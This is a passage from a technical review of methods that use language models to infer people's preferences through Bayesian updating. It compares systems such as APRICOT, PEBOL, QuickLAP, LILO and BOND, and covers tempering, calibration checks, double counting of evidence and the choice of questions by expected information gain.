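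Wang and colleagues tested APRICOT in 2024 on 100 simulated cases. In each, the system saw two demonstrations of someone putting groceries away and then had to work out where six new items should go. A language model that knew the true preference answered the questions. There were three baselines:

| Method | Correct preference found | Questions asked, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the demonstrations, ask nothing | 35% | 0 |
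| One prompt asks, stops and concludes | 39% | about 7.7 |
| Five candidate preferences, language model asks and picks | 43% | about 4.0 |
| APRICOT | 58% | 2.15 |

The third baseline is the most informative because it had the same five candidates as APRICOT and differed only in leaving the questions and the conclusion to a language model. In Wang and colleagues' example, it misread a "no" and chose the wrong candidate. The 15-point difference is about two standard errors with 100 cases, so it is probably real but not precisely measured. The result also comes from older models. APRICOT used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the likelihoods and GPT-4 or GPT-4o for everything else, and current models would make fewer of the errors that hurt the baselines.

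Wang and colleagues sorted the 42 failures by cause. In 11 cases, none of the candidates matched the true preference. In 15 cases, a language model answered a question wrongly, six times while estimating likelihoods and nine times while playing the user. Eight failures came from disagreements about categories, such as whether a tomato is a fruit. The rest came from errors in judging plans or reading the demonstrations. The simulated user therefore caused about a fifth of the failures, and a real person might not have made those mistakes. Bad likelihoods also limited the system in another way. For preferences with exceptions or conditions, a stricter stopping rule led to more questions but lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the wrong answers, because the system treats each one as evidence when it updates its belief.

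Computing the likelihoods also used the most tokens, about 60% of APRICOT's total. With five candidates and 20 possible questions, APRICOT made 100 role-play calls, which used about 200,000 tokens and took 3.3 minutes. It made these calls before the conversation began, so choosing each question afterwards took only milliseconds. This is possible because every question and every possible answer is known in advance. APRICOT could not compute likelihoods ahead of time for whatever a traveller might say about dinner.

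### Entailment between a preference and an item

Austin and colleagues' system, PEBOL, represents a belief about each item, so it scores items instead of hypotheses about the person. It uses natural language inference, a task in which a model estimates whether one piece of text implies another. For example, "I want to watch Iron Man" implies "I want to watch a superhero movie".

The program asks a question such as whether the person likes patriotic films. A "yes" becomes the short text "patriotic", and a "no" becomes "not patriotic". For every film $i$, a small language model then estimates the probability $w_i$ that the film's description implies that text. (This $w_i$ is a score, not a preference weight.) The tallies for and against each film are the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible utilities, and the program adds the score to them:

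$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i + w_i, \qquad \beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + (1 - w_i)$$

A film's expected utility is $\alpha_i/(\alpha_i+\beta_i)$. Both tallies start at 1, so the expected utility starts at 0.5. If the film's description implies "patriotic" with probability 0.9 and the person says "yes", the tallies become 1.9 and 1.1, and the expected utility rises to 0.63.

This rule is an approximation to Bayes' rule. Austin and colleagues assume that a person with utility $u_i$ for a film would find it relevant with probability $u_i$, and that the entailment is true with probability $w_i$ if it is relevant and $1-w_i$ if not. The likelihood is therefore

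$$P(\text{entailment} \mid u_i) = u_i w_i + (1-u_i)(1-w_i)$$

The exact posterior is a mixture of Beta curves, and the number of curves would grow exponentially with the number of replies. So the program replaces the mixture with a single curve that has approximately the same mean.

The approximation goes wrong when a reply carries no information about a film. If $w_i$ is 0.5, the likelihood is 0.5 whatever the utility, and Bayes' rule leaves the belief unchanged. PEBOL's rule still adds 0.5 to each tally. For a film with tallies of 3 and 1, the expected utility drops from 0.75 to 0.70, and the belief becomes slightly more certain. Such replies may be common, since most film descriptions neither imply nor contradict most preferences. The inference model has a "neutral" category for these cases, but PEBOL drops it and divides the probability between entailment and contradiction.

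The entailment score measures how well a film matches what the person said, not how likely a fan of that film would have been to say it. PEBOL therefore lacks the advantage of the likelihood in Lin and colleagues' booking game, which accounted for what else the person could have said. Austin and colleagues also assume that each reply is independent of the earlier dialogue, so replies to two questions about nearly the same thing count as separate pieces of evidence.

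A 2024 test of PEBOL used 100 items from each of three collections: films from MovieLens, Philadelphia restaurants from Yelp, and recipes from Recipe-MPR. Each collection had 100 users, simulated by GPT-3.5, who each liked exactly one item and could answer only "yes" or "no". The baselines were GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, which each received all 100 descriptions and the conversation so far and performed the whole task on their own.

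The table gives each system's mean reciprocal rank after ten questions. A system scores 1 if the person's item is first in its recommendations, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth, and 0 if it is lower. Guessing would average about 0.03. PEBOL picks an item and has GPT-3.5 write a question about it, and the table shows separate results for picking items at random and for the best picking strategy on each dataset.

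| Dataset | GPT-3.5 alone | Gemini Pro alone | PEBOL, random picks | PEBOL, best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Films | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Recipes | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

PEBOL clearly beat GPT-3.5 on restaurants. Against Gemini Pro, the 95% confidence intervals overlap on all three datasets, and on recipes there is almost no difference. With random picks, PEBOL still beat both baselines on restaurants, so keeping a tally for each item was useful even without a good choice of questions. On recipes, random picks did worse than either baseline.

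Another part of the gain came from not repeating questions. When the question generator was not given the topics already covered, the restaurant score fell from 0.27 to 0.16, slightly below Gemini Pro's. PEBOL still performed well when Austin and colleagues replaced a quarter or half of the answers with random ones. On restaurants, every version with fractional scores still beat both baselines, and on the other datasets at least one version did. Fractional scores generally worked better than scores rounded to 0 or 1. These results come from 2023 models, and they do not establish that PEBOL would beat a current model with the same 100 descriptions in its prompt.

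### A remark as a shift in the weights

Scoring takes a lot of computation when there are many hypotheses, and continuous weights allow infinitely many. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having a language model translate each remark into a change in the weights. In this system, a person can correct a self-driving car or a robot arm by hand while talking. A driver might turn the wheel and say "Stay away from the cones!" The wheel movement alone is ambiguous, because it takes the car away from the cones but also out of its lane and perhaps towards a puddle.

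GPT-4o processes the remark in two calls. The first marks each feature as relevant or not. The second gives each feature a shift $\mu_i$, which is how much its weight should change, and a confidence $m_i$ between 0 and 1. The program then treats the shift as a noisy reading of the difference between the person's true weight $w_i$ and the current estimate $\hat w_i$:

$$\mu_i \sim \mathcal{N}\left(w_i - \hat w_i,\; \sigma_i^2\right), \qquad \sigma_i^2 = k^2\left(\frac{1-m_i}{\varepsilon + m_i}\right)^2$$

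$\mathcal{N}$ is the bell curve, $k$ is a scale that the designer chooses, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. High confidence means a small variance. The prior for each weight is another bell curve, centred on the current estimate. Its variance is about 1 for relevant features and almost zero for the others, so the weights of irrelevant features hardly move. With $\Lambda_i$ for one over the prior variance and $\Delta\Phi_i$ for how much the physical correction changed feature $i$, the most probable new weight is

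$$\hat w_i^{\text{new}} = \hat w_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

When the model is confident, $\sigma_i^2$ is close to zero and the weight moves by nearly the full shift. When the model is not confident, the physical correction dominates.

The formula can also handle the traveller's remark, which comes with no physical correction. Suppose the current weight on a short journey is 0.5 and the model suggests raising it by 0.3. With $k$ and the prior variance both set to 1, a confidence of 0.8 gives a new weight of 0.78, a confidence of 0.5 gives 0.65, and a confidence of 0.2 gives 0.52. The result therefore depends heavily on the confidence, which is simply a number the model outputs.

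### What a parsed remark has to satisfy

Abi Nader and colleagues considered modelling the probability of the words themselves but judged it infeasible because it would require a model of how people choose their sentences. Treating the shift as data avoids this but requires other assumptions. They list the main ones. The shifts must be right on average, and the stated confidence must reflect how wrong the shifts tend to be. The person's preferences must stay fixed during the session. The formula also treats errors in different features as independent, although misreading one remark will probably cause errors in several features at once.

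A measurement should also contain only new information, and QuickLAP meets this requirement less well. The language model is given the change in each feature from the physical correction before it suggests a shift, and the formula then adds the same correction through $\Delta\Phi_i$. Using the correction to interpret the person's words is reasonable, but the formula doesn't remove the overlap, so the program may count the correction twice. The prompt also includes the current weights. If the model adjusts its answer towards them, the program counts the prior twice as well.

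After each correction, the program keeps the new weights but resets their variance to the same prior value. This is fine for a car that only has to react to corrections, but an elicitation system that has to decide whether to ask another question would need to keep the updated variance.

In simulations, the error was the squared distance between the learned and true weights after scaling both to the same length. On the robot arm, it was 0.102 with physical corrections alone, 0.044 with QuickLAP, and 0.043 with a version that used only the language model's shifts. The driving tests covered four road layouts and six phrases. There, the error was about 0.51 with physical corrections alone, while QuickLAP's was 0.28 with "Be careful" and 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone." These reductions of 46% and 67% are less than the "over 70%" in the paper's abstract. Vague remarks still helped because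 the model's input included what the steering had changed. Without that information, the error was much higher.

The more useful evidence comes from 15 non-expert drivers, who used a steering wheel and spoke freely. QuickLAP had a lower error than either physical corrections alone ($p = 0.040$) or language alone ($p = 0.015$), and the drivers preferred it to both. They found it easier to understand than physical corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use. In simulation, language alone had done as well as QuickLAP because the scripted phrases matched the features. Real drivers said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any single feature. One driver said "coin" instead of "cone", and the model inferred the intended word from the scene.

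The study has two limitations for elicitation. First, the drivers had watched the behaviour they were supposed to teach, so they were not expressing their own preferences. Second, QuickLAP never learns from words alone. To keep the system stable, the program caps each shift at five times the change that the physical correction made in that feature. If the correction did not affect a feature, the cap is zero, so the traveller's remark about dinner would have no effect.

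### A remark as a set of comparisons

LILO, the system for engineering design by Kobalczyk and colleagues, turns remarks into comparisons between options. In each round, the program tries out several designs and asks the person two questions in ordinary language. It then shows a language model the results, the whole conversation and a summary of it, and asks which of two designs the person would prefer, repeating this for up to 64 pairs. The program passes the model's answers to a Gaussian process as if the person had made the comparisons, using the probit formula to allow for mistakes. It discards these answers after each round and generates new ones, so a later remark can change how the model interprets an earlier one.

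Treating the labels as data assumes that their errors are mostly independent, but all 64 labels come from one model's reading of a few messages. If the model misinterprets a sentence, many labels will be wrong in the same direction. The Gaussian process can smooth out random errors, but it will fit a consistent error as if it were a real preference.

Even correct labels can overstate the evidence in a remark. In the flight example, suppose the model reads "I'll pay more to be home by dinner" and labels the fast flight as preferred in five pairs of flights, each as far apart as the original two. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each label favours the time-minded traveller over the price-minded one by about 6 to 1, so the five together favour the time-minded traveller by about 8,100 to 1. The direct score for the same remark gave 12 to 1. LILO estimates the noise in its labels from the data,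 which may reduce this effect, but labels that agree with one another look like low noise.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested LILO on ten simulated problems, including vehicle safety, room temperature and neural network design, running each for eight rounds and repeating it 32 times. Llama 3.3 70B played both the assistant and the person. Two baselines received the same conversation but used a language model to propose the next designs. Two others used standard Bayesian optimisation, one with error-free comparisons and one with exact utilities. LILO improved fastest, especially in the first few rounds. The language-model baselines often started well where the quantities had familiar meanings, but then barely improved. The standard methods caught up in longer runs.

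With one message per round, LILO matched or beat standard methods that received as many as 8 to 16 comparisons or exact utilities per round. A sentence can carry more information than a comparison because it can describe the whole trade-off instead of two points on it. But the experiment favored language, because few people could describe their preferences as exactly as the simulated person did. It had a written description of the true utility function and a table with the utility of every result. The experimenters also wrote its opening message, which on one problem gave the ideal value of every outcome.

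In a smaller experiment, the language model estimated the probability that the person would be satisfied with each design, instead of comparing pairs of designs. The program fitted an ordinary Gaussian process to those estimates and left everything else unchanged. Comparisons gave a better model of the person's utility and led to better designs. Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that people, too, are more consistent when they compare two things than when they rate one. This agrees with Eichelbeck and colleagues' flat search, where a ranking of features worked better than exact weights.

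### Calls, expressiveness and inspection

The methods differ in how much work they require for each reply and in what they can learn from it.

| Method | Model calls | What it can learn | What a developer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the words | One per hypothesis | Anything the hypotheses can express | The scores, but not the reasons for them |
| Yes-or-no role-play | One per hypothesis and question, made in advance | Anything the hypotheses can express, from closed questions only | Each simulated answer |
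| Entailment | One per item, with a small model | Which items fit, one at a time | The score of each item |
| Shift and confidence | Two per remark | Changes in the weights of known features | The proposed change to each weight |
| Pairwise labels | One per pair, up to 64 per round | Anything visible in the descriptions of the options | Each label and its written reason |

Scoring three hypotheses takes few calls to the language model, but scoring 200 particles on ten remarks would take 2,000. QuickLAP's method would take 20. It would also avoid the new judgements that scoring needs whenever the program moves its particles, because a formula can score any weight vector against a shift and a variance.

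Scoring can represent more complicated evidence than a shift with a confidence can. Suppose the traveller says, "If the meeting goes ahead I'll be in a rush, otherwise I just want the cheapest." A scoring method can give high scores to both the time-minded and the price-minded traveller and a low score to the balanced traveller. A shift has to go in one direction, or stay near zero and lose the information.

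Both kinds of method can miss what the features leave out. The remark about dinner concerns arrival time, so a two-hour flight that leaves at eight in the evening would not help. A program whose only features are price and journey time will still rate that flight as a good one, however well the language model understood the sentence. Pairwise labels partly solve this, because the language model can use arrival times when it compares two flights. Kobalczyk and colleagues used LILO to tune a system that writes news summaries, with the language model comparing the texts themselves. But the Gaussian process must still be able to relate the labels to its inputs.

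Parsing is easier to check than scoring. A traveller can reject "Raise the weight on short journeys by 0.3", but few people could say whether 0.60 and 0.25 are the right scores for a sentence. Editable sentences like those in *From Weights to Words* would also work for a parsed remark, and would let the person catch misreadings that the model's confidence does not reveal, though they would also give the person more to read and answer.

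Neither QuickLAP nor LILO was compared with a scoring method, so there is no direct test of which approach learns more from the same conversation. The closest evidence is Lin and colleagues' booking game, in which scoring did better. But the game used small networks trained on a single task, and a current language model may be much better at parsing.

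## Whether the model's scores are calibrated enough to multiply

Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods, so errors in a language model's scores can compound. One somewhat wrong score shifts the posterior a little, but after a dozen remarks the program has multiplied a dozen scores for each hypothesis. If those scores all err in the same direction, or count the same evidence repeatedly, the program can become almost certain without good reason.

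### One remark counted three times

Suppose the traveller says, "I'll pay more to be home by dinner," and repeats the point in two later messages. Each time, the language model gives the same scores as before (0.05, 0.60 and 0.25). A program that treats the three messages as separate evidence multiplies by all three sets of scores.

| Traveller | Remark counted once | Counted three times | Counted three times, each score raised to the power 1/3 |
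|---|---|---|---|
| Price-minded | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.056 |
| Time-minded | 0.667 | 0.932 | 0.667 |
| Balanced | 0.278 | 0.067 | 0.278 |

The odds that the traveller is time-minded rather than price-minded rise from 12:1 to 1,728:1. Uncertainty falls from 1.13 bits to 0.36, although the traveller has said nothing new. A system that stops asking questions at 90% confidence would stop here.

Multiplying the scores is correct only if the remarks are conditionally independent, meaning that for a traveller with known weights, one remark doesn't change the probability of the next. Without that assumption, the likelihood of three remarks is

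$$P(e_1, e_2, e_3 \mid w) = P(e_1 \mid w)\,P(e_2 \mid e_1, w)\,P(e_3 \mid e_1, e_2, w)$$

Someone who has made a point once is fairly likely to make it again, whatever their weights, so the second and third factors are similar for every hypothesis and nearly cancel when the posterior is normalized. The program in the example used $P(e_1 \mid w)$ for both instead. People rarely repeat themselves exactly in real conversations, but they do return to their strongest preferences, as the customers did in Lin and colleagues' booking game.

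The assumption is common because it makes the posterior a simple product. Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026) adopt it in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, where a language model predicts how each of a set of personas would answer survey questions. They note that traditional adaptive tests make it too. The assumption is more plausible for a fixed list of different questions than for free conversation.

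Scores can also be too extreme even when the remarks are independent. If the correct odds for a remark are 4 to 1 but the model's scores give 12 to 1, three such remarks produce odds of 1,728 to 1 instead of 64 to 1. Random errors partly cancel over a long conversation, but consistent errors accumulate because each remark adds another one to the logarithm of the odds.

### Tempering and clipping

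The last column of the table uses tempering, which raises each likelihood to a power $\alpha$ below one:

$$P_\alpha(w \mid e_1, \dots, e_n) \propto P(w) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(e_t \mid w)^{\alpha}$$

Raising each likelihood to a power $\alpha$ gives what statisticians call a power posterior, or a tempered, fractional or generalised posterior. Some systems specify a temperature $T$ instead, with $\alpha = 1/T$, so a higher temperature gives the evidence less weight. If the same remark appears three times, an exponent of 1/3 makes the three factors multiply to the likelihood of a single copy.

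*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, explains why this can help even without repetition. When the likelihood is wrong, the posterior still narrows as data accumulate, but its width no longer reflects the real uncertainty. A lower exponent gives the evidence less weight relative to the prior. But one exponent generally cannot correct the width for every parameter. In an elicitation system, the language model might score remarks about price well and remarks about comfort badly, and a single exponent would discount both equally.

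If the likelihood is right, the best exponent is one, as *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) notes, so tempering accurate scores discards useful evidence. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) adds that we should not use Bayes' rule to choose the exponent, because the exponent is meant to correct that rule. We need another criterion, such as how well the posterior predicts test data. For preferences, that means collecting choices from real people before deploying the system.

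Theory does suggest a value when the only problem is overlap. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result for reports with normally distributed errors: $k$ reports whose errors have correlation $\rho$ are worth $k/[1+(k-1)\rho]$ independent ones. Dividing by $k$ gives the matching exponent:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The exponent is 1/3 for three exact copies and 1/2 for three remarks with a correlation of 0.5. *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence* (2026), on diagnosis from brain recordings, uses an exponent of 1/2 for two overlapping summaries of the same signal. Their true correlation is unknown, as it is for a traveller's remarks, but 1/2 is correct if the summaries are duplicates and cautious otherwise.

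Shao and colleagues also tested whether language models can allow for overlap themselves. Each of their 2,976 puzzles had two sources with three reports each, and the prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly they overlapped. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning switched off, counted three identical copies as about 2.9 independent reports. An instruction to count each source only once helped Haiku with copies. But when the reports were independent, the same instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate, because they followed it and discarded real evidence.

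The task is harder in a conversation, where nothing states how much the remarks overlap. Even when told about the overlap, a weaker model may not adjust for it. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two small models accepted many more false claims when they saw three reports instead of one, and they ignored a note that the copies came from a single source. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account.

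Clipping is a cruder safeguard that limits the logarithm of each score to a fixed range, such as −3 to 3, so that no single remark can rule out a hypothesis. It does not correct for repetition. The lowest score in the example, 0.05, has a logarithm of almost exactly −3, so this range would leave all three scores unchanged. A range of −1 to 1 would erase the difference between the scores for the price-minded and balanced travellers.

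### How to test calibration

Accuracy, the share of cases in which the hypothesis rated most probable is true, does not reveal any of this. Suppose that among travellers who make the dinner remark, 5.6% are price-minded, 66.7% time-minded and 27.8% balanced. Whether a program counts the remark once or three times, it will always choose "time-minded" and be right in two-thirds of cases.

Two other measures, the Brier score and log-loss (here in bits), do show the difference. The Brier score is the average squared gap between each hypothesis's probability and the truth (1 for the true hypothesis, 0 for the others).

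| Belief | Accuracy | Brier score | Log-loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ignoring the remark | 33% | 0.222 | 1.58 |
| Remark counted once | 67% | 0.158 | 1.13 |
| Remark counted three times | 67% | 0.198 | 1.75 |

The program that counts the remark three times has a better Brier score than one that ignores it, but a worse log-loss. One traveller in 18 is price-minded, while the program put the probability at about one in 1,900. Such mistakes may be tolerable in a system that only recommends a flight. They matter more if the system has to correct its estimate later, because it takes a lot of contrary evidence to overcome odds of 1,900 to 1.

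A reliability curve shows the confidence levels at which a system is overconfident. The tester sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence and plots the share that were correct in each bin. For a calibrated system, the points lie on the diagonal. The program that counted the remark three times would have a point at 93% confidence and 67% accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. For this program, it would be 0.265. A low ECE isn't enough by itself, because a program that ignored every remark and always stated the population shares would have an ECE of zero.

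Nobody can look up a real person's true weights, so the tester can instead have the program predict later choices and check whether people pick a flight about 80% of the time when the predicted probability is 80%. This tests the posterior and the choice formula together, so a badly chosen $\beta$ would also show up as miscalibration.

If the test reveals overconfidence, the builder can correct the final probabilities. *BALAR* (2026), which describes a system that asks questions and keeps an explicit belief, raises each final probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales. For each test case, the program fits $\tau$ on all the other cases. This correction can make a posterior less extreme, but it never changes which hypothesis is most probable. If the program applies it only at the end, it also can't prevent the system from ending its questions too early.

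### BOND and the newest message

Cui and Lin test most directly whether a language model's scores can be multiplied over a conversation. In their bargaining agent, BOND, a fine-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters scores how well the dialogue fits each of the six possible rankings. The program applies a temperature of 25, clips the scores to the range −3 to 3, and converts them into a posterior. It then lists every possible division of the packages and picks one using its own points and the other camper's expected points.

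The test used 150 dialogues between real people, whose rankings the experimenters had assigned. The program had to state a belief at 1,054 turns in these dialogues. With six possible rankings, a uniform guess has a Brier score of 0.139, and complete certainty about a wrong ranking has a score of 0.333.

| Method | Brier score | Top ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| BOND, scoring the whole dialogue | 0.085 | not reported |
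| 8B model trained to imitate BOND | 0.114 | 52% |
| Keyword rules | 0.134 | 19% |
| Uniform guess | 0.139 | 17% |
| 8B model trained on the true rankings | 0.163 | 45% |
| 8B model asked directly for probabilities | 0.163 | 13% |
| Scoring only the newest message and multiplying, best setting | 0.176 | 13% |
| Prompted 70B model, share of five votes | 0.194 | not reported |

Two of the methods have the same Brier score of 0.163, although one finds the right ranking 45% of the time and the other only 13%. The more accurate method scores no better because it puts too much confidence in wrong rankings.

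The version that looks most like textbook Bayesian updating scored only the newest message and multiplied the result into the previous posterior. It was worse than a uniform guess at every setting, and its posterior got worse as the dialogue went on. Cui and Lin tried six temperatures from 1 to 100 and five clipping ranges. Higher temperatures improved the Brier score from 0.230 to 0.176, but only by moving the posterior closer to uniform, and accuracy stayed between 12% and 13%.

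Tempering could not have fixed this version, because it makes a belief less confident without changing which ranking it favours. A planner with a uniform belief should get 17% of rankings right if it breaks ties at random, but Cui and Lin report 12.4%, presumably because their planner always takes the first ranking on the list. The single-message version had almost the same accuracy, so it may have favoured one ranking in nearly every dialogue, whatever the camper said, with each message strengthening the same bias.

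The experiment therefore shows that this model's scores for isolated messages were useless, but it does not show that multiplication fails in general. A message such as "that works for me" means little without the offer before it. The chain rule requires the probability of the newest message given the earlier ones, and Cui and Lin did not test showing the model the whole dialogue while scoring only the newest message. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, report better preference estimates from a system that extracts cues from each utterance, converts them into probabilities and updates a belief during the negotiation.

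### How much of BOND is Bayesian

BOND's published update rule multiplies the new scores by the posterior from the previous turn, but the successful version scores the whole dialogue at each turn. If that version also carries the posterior forward, it counts the opening message again at every scored turn, or about seven times in an average test dialogue. A temperature of 25 might partly hide this overcounting.

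Alternatively, the program may start from the uniform prior at every turn. A uniform prior cancels in Bayes' rule, so the posterior would then be each of the six scores divided by their total. Cui and Lin give a uniform starting prior, and mention a prior carried over from earlier turns only for the single-message version. This suggests a fresh start each turn, but neither the main text nor the appendices confirm it.

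In either case, the language model combines most of the evidence itself by reading the whole dialogue, which is close to updating a belief inside the model's context. Cui and Lin credit this to the model's attention mechanism, not to "Bayesian multiplication". The explicit part is still useful because it requires a score for every ranking, gives a belief that a tester can check, and passes that belief to a planner that has to use it.

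The comparison with the 70B model is less informative than it looks. That model had no fine-tuning for the task, and its "posterior" was the share of five sampled answers that named each ranking, so every probability was a multiple of 20%. If the votes were independent, having only five would add at most 0.028 to the Brier score. Subtracting all of that would still leave the model at 0.166, worse than a uniform guess. Vote shares measure how consistently a model answers, which Arcanjo and colleagues found to be a poor guide to the real uncertainty about a person.

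Cui and Lin trained a second 8B model to imitate BOND by writing out a posterior and then an action. This model was considerably overconfident. Its average confidence in its top ranking was 72.5%, but that ranking was right only 51.8% of the time. Cui and Lin describe its beliefs as well calibrated because its Brier score of 0.114 beats the uniform guess, but the Brier score combines accuracy with calibration, and here good accuracy made up for the overconfidence.

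The imitator's stated belief also had little effect on its behaviour. When Cui and Lin replaced the posterior with complete certainty about a wrong ranking, the action changed on only 1.8% of turns. When they replaced it with the correct ranking, the action changed on 1.5%. A version trained without any posterior predicted people's decisions slightly better. In the original BOND, the planner uses the posterior to calculate the offer, so a false belief can change it.

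### Multiplying evidence in forecasting

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems coordinating several models and tools should keep an explicit belief outside the language model. They recommend tempering and recalibration because the models' messages may overlap or be hard to interpret as evidence. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested such an update on yes-or-no questions about future events.

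Murphy's main system searches the web and, after each search, has a language model write a new probability and a summary of the evidence. There is no multiplication. For comparison, Murphy replayed the same searches on 80 questions with an explicit update. In separate calls, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the answer were yes, $r_t(1)$, and if it were no, $r_t(0)$. The program then added up the evidence on the scale of log-odds:

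$$\text{logit}\, b_T = \text{logit}\, b_0 + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{r_t(1) + 0.5}{r_t(0) + 0.5}$$

Here $b_0$ is the prior probability of yes, $b_T$ is the posterior after $T$ searches, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Ratings of 8 and 1 would favour yes by 5.7 to 1. Adding 0.5 to each rating prevents a zero from making an outcome impossible, and limits the likelihood ratio from any one search to 21 to 1. Asking the model for the log-likelihood ratio in a single call worked less well, because the values were exaggerated and often had the wrong sign.

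Murphy reports results as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. The prior alone scored 63.08, the best explicit version 65.73 and the model's own update 70.38. As ordinary Brier scores, these are about 0.136, 0.117 and 0.088.

The best explicit version used an exponent of 0.35. In that version, the model rated short summaries of the search results, with the earlier evidence included in the prompt. When the model rated raw results without that evidence, the best exponent was 0.05, so the ratings had almost no effect. In one version the best exponent was zero. Murphy chose each exponent on the same 80 questions used for the comparison, which favoured the explicit methods, but they still did worse than the model's own updates. However, the ratings came from a smaller model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced the paper's headline results. If the model's own updates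 came from Pro, part of the gap comes from the difference between models.

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite against a different baseline. Its program shows a language model one piece of evidence at a time, and the model describes in set phrases how strongly that piece supports each outcome. The program turns the phrases into likelihoods and combines them with a prior. The baseline gave the same model all the evidence in one prompt and asked for a forecast. On the subset of questions Chen and colleagues used for detailed tests, the program had a Brier score of 0.206, compared with 0.269 for the baseline, and an expected calibration error of 0.088, compared with 0.184. Giving the baseline the same prior closed only part of the gap.

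Unlike Murphy's explicit update, Chen and colleagues' method groups evidence from the same source and keeps one item from each group. Without this step, ECE rose from 0.088 to 0.158. With it, an exponent of one gave slightly better results than 0.5 or 2. Removing duplicates before multiplying may therefore work better than discounting everything afterwards.

Some of this should apply to preferences. Murphy's low exponents give reason not to assume that a model's ratings are already likelihoods, and a builder could group a traveller's remarks by topic, much as Chen and colleagues group web pages by source. The finding about which method performs best is less likely to carry over. A forecasting model has a great deal of information about the world that it can use to check whether a forecast is sensible, but it has no comparable information about a stranger's tastes. The builder can also fit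 the exponent to the outcomes of past forecasts, but can do the same for preferences only if the system observes later choices.

### Confidences that do not add up

A program could avoid likelihoods by asking a language model how probable each kind of traveller is. The answers should total 100%, since exactly one hypothesis is true. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) checked such totals on factual questions with four possible answers, asking six open-weight models for their confidence in each answer separately. Depending on how they asked, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the prompt presented the answer as the user's, and between 198% and 315% when it presented the answer as the model's own. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in answers presented as its own.

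Rescaling makes the probabilities total 100% but doesn't change their ratios, which are right only if the model inflated every probability by the same factor. Suppose the right probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model adds 0.3 to each, so that they total 190%. Rescaling gives 0.53, 0.26 and 0.21, and the odds between the first and last are 2.5 to 1 instead of 7 to 1.

Likelihoods need a different check, which is that the probabilities of all possible replies under the same hypothesis must add up to one. If a model estimates that a price-minded traveller would answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.7 and, in a separate call, "no" with probability 0.6, at least one number is wrong. APRICOT's formula prevents this by dividing the probability between the two words, but the question's wording can still affect the result.

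*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tests how wording affects a model's probabilities by asking whether a label applies and whether it does not. It compares Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, with the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. The two answers' probabilities should sum to one. On average, the sum was off by 0.064 for Jev. For Qwen, it was off by 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from its first token. With the first-token method, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Jev's probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels added up to 114% on average, so a model trained to give calibrated probabilities can still give inconsistent ones.

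The size of the problem varies a good deal. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures inconsistency in stock forecasts by the profit a bettor could lock in against them. This profit varied across the 15 models tested, and for GPT-OSS-120B it averaged only 0.2% of the amount staked. Training can also reduce the problem. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model rewarded for calibrated confidence during training gave confidence totals closer to 100%.

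*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats checking whether a model's answers follow the rules of probability as separate from checking calibration. Answers that break the rules cannot all come from one consistent belief, but following them doesn't make the answers correct. The checks are practical for preference elicitation because they don't require knowing the person's true preferences. A builder can ask the model how each kind of traveller would answer "Would you pay more to arrive earlier?" and "Would you refuse to pay more to arrive earlier?", and find inconsistent scores before a real traveller uses the system.

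## Writing candidate questions and choosing the most informative

After the remark about dinner, the program assigns a probability of 0.056 to the price-minded traveller, 0.667 to the time-minded one and 0.278 to the balanced one. It could now ask about meals, seats, airports or money, but most of the answers would hardly change these probabilities. To choose well, it needs candidate questions and a prediction of how much the answer to each would reveal. Hybrid systems use a language model to write the questions, make the predictions or both, and then choose a question by arithmetic.

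### Expected information gain

Most of these systems rank questions by expected information gain (EIG), a measure that *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. EIG is the average drop in uncertainty about the person's preferences:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(w) - \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,H(w \mid y, q)$$

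$H(w)$ is the entropy of the current belief, and $H(w \mid y, q)$ is the entropy after answer $y$ to question $q$. The program must choose a question before it receives the answer, so it averages over the possible answers. The overall probability of each answer is $P(y \mid q) = \sum_w P(w)\,P(y \mid w, q)$.

A second form is often easier to compute. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(w \mid y, q)}{P(w)} = \frac{P(y \mid w, q)}{P(y \mid q)}$$

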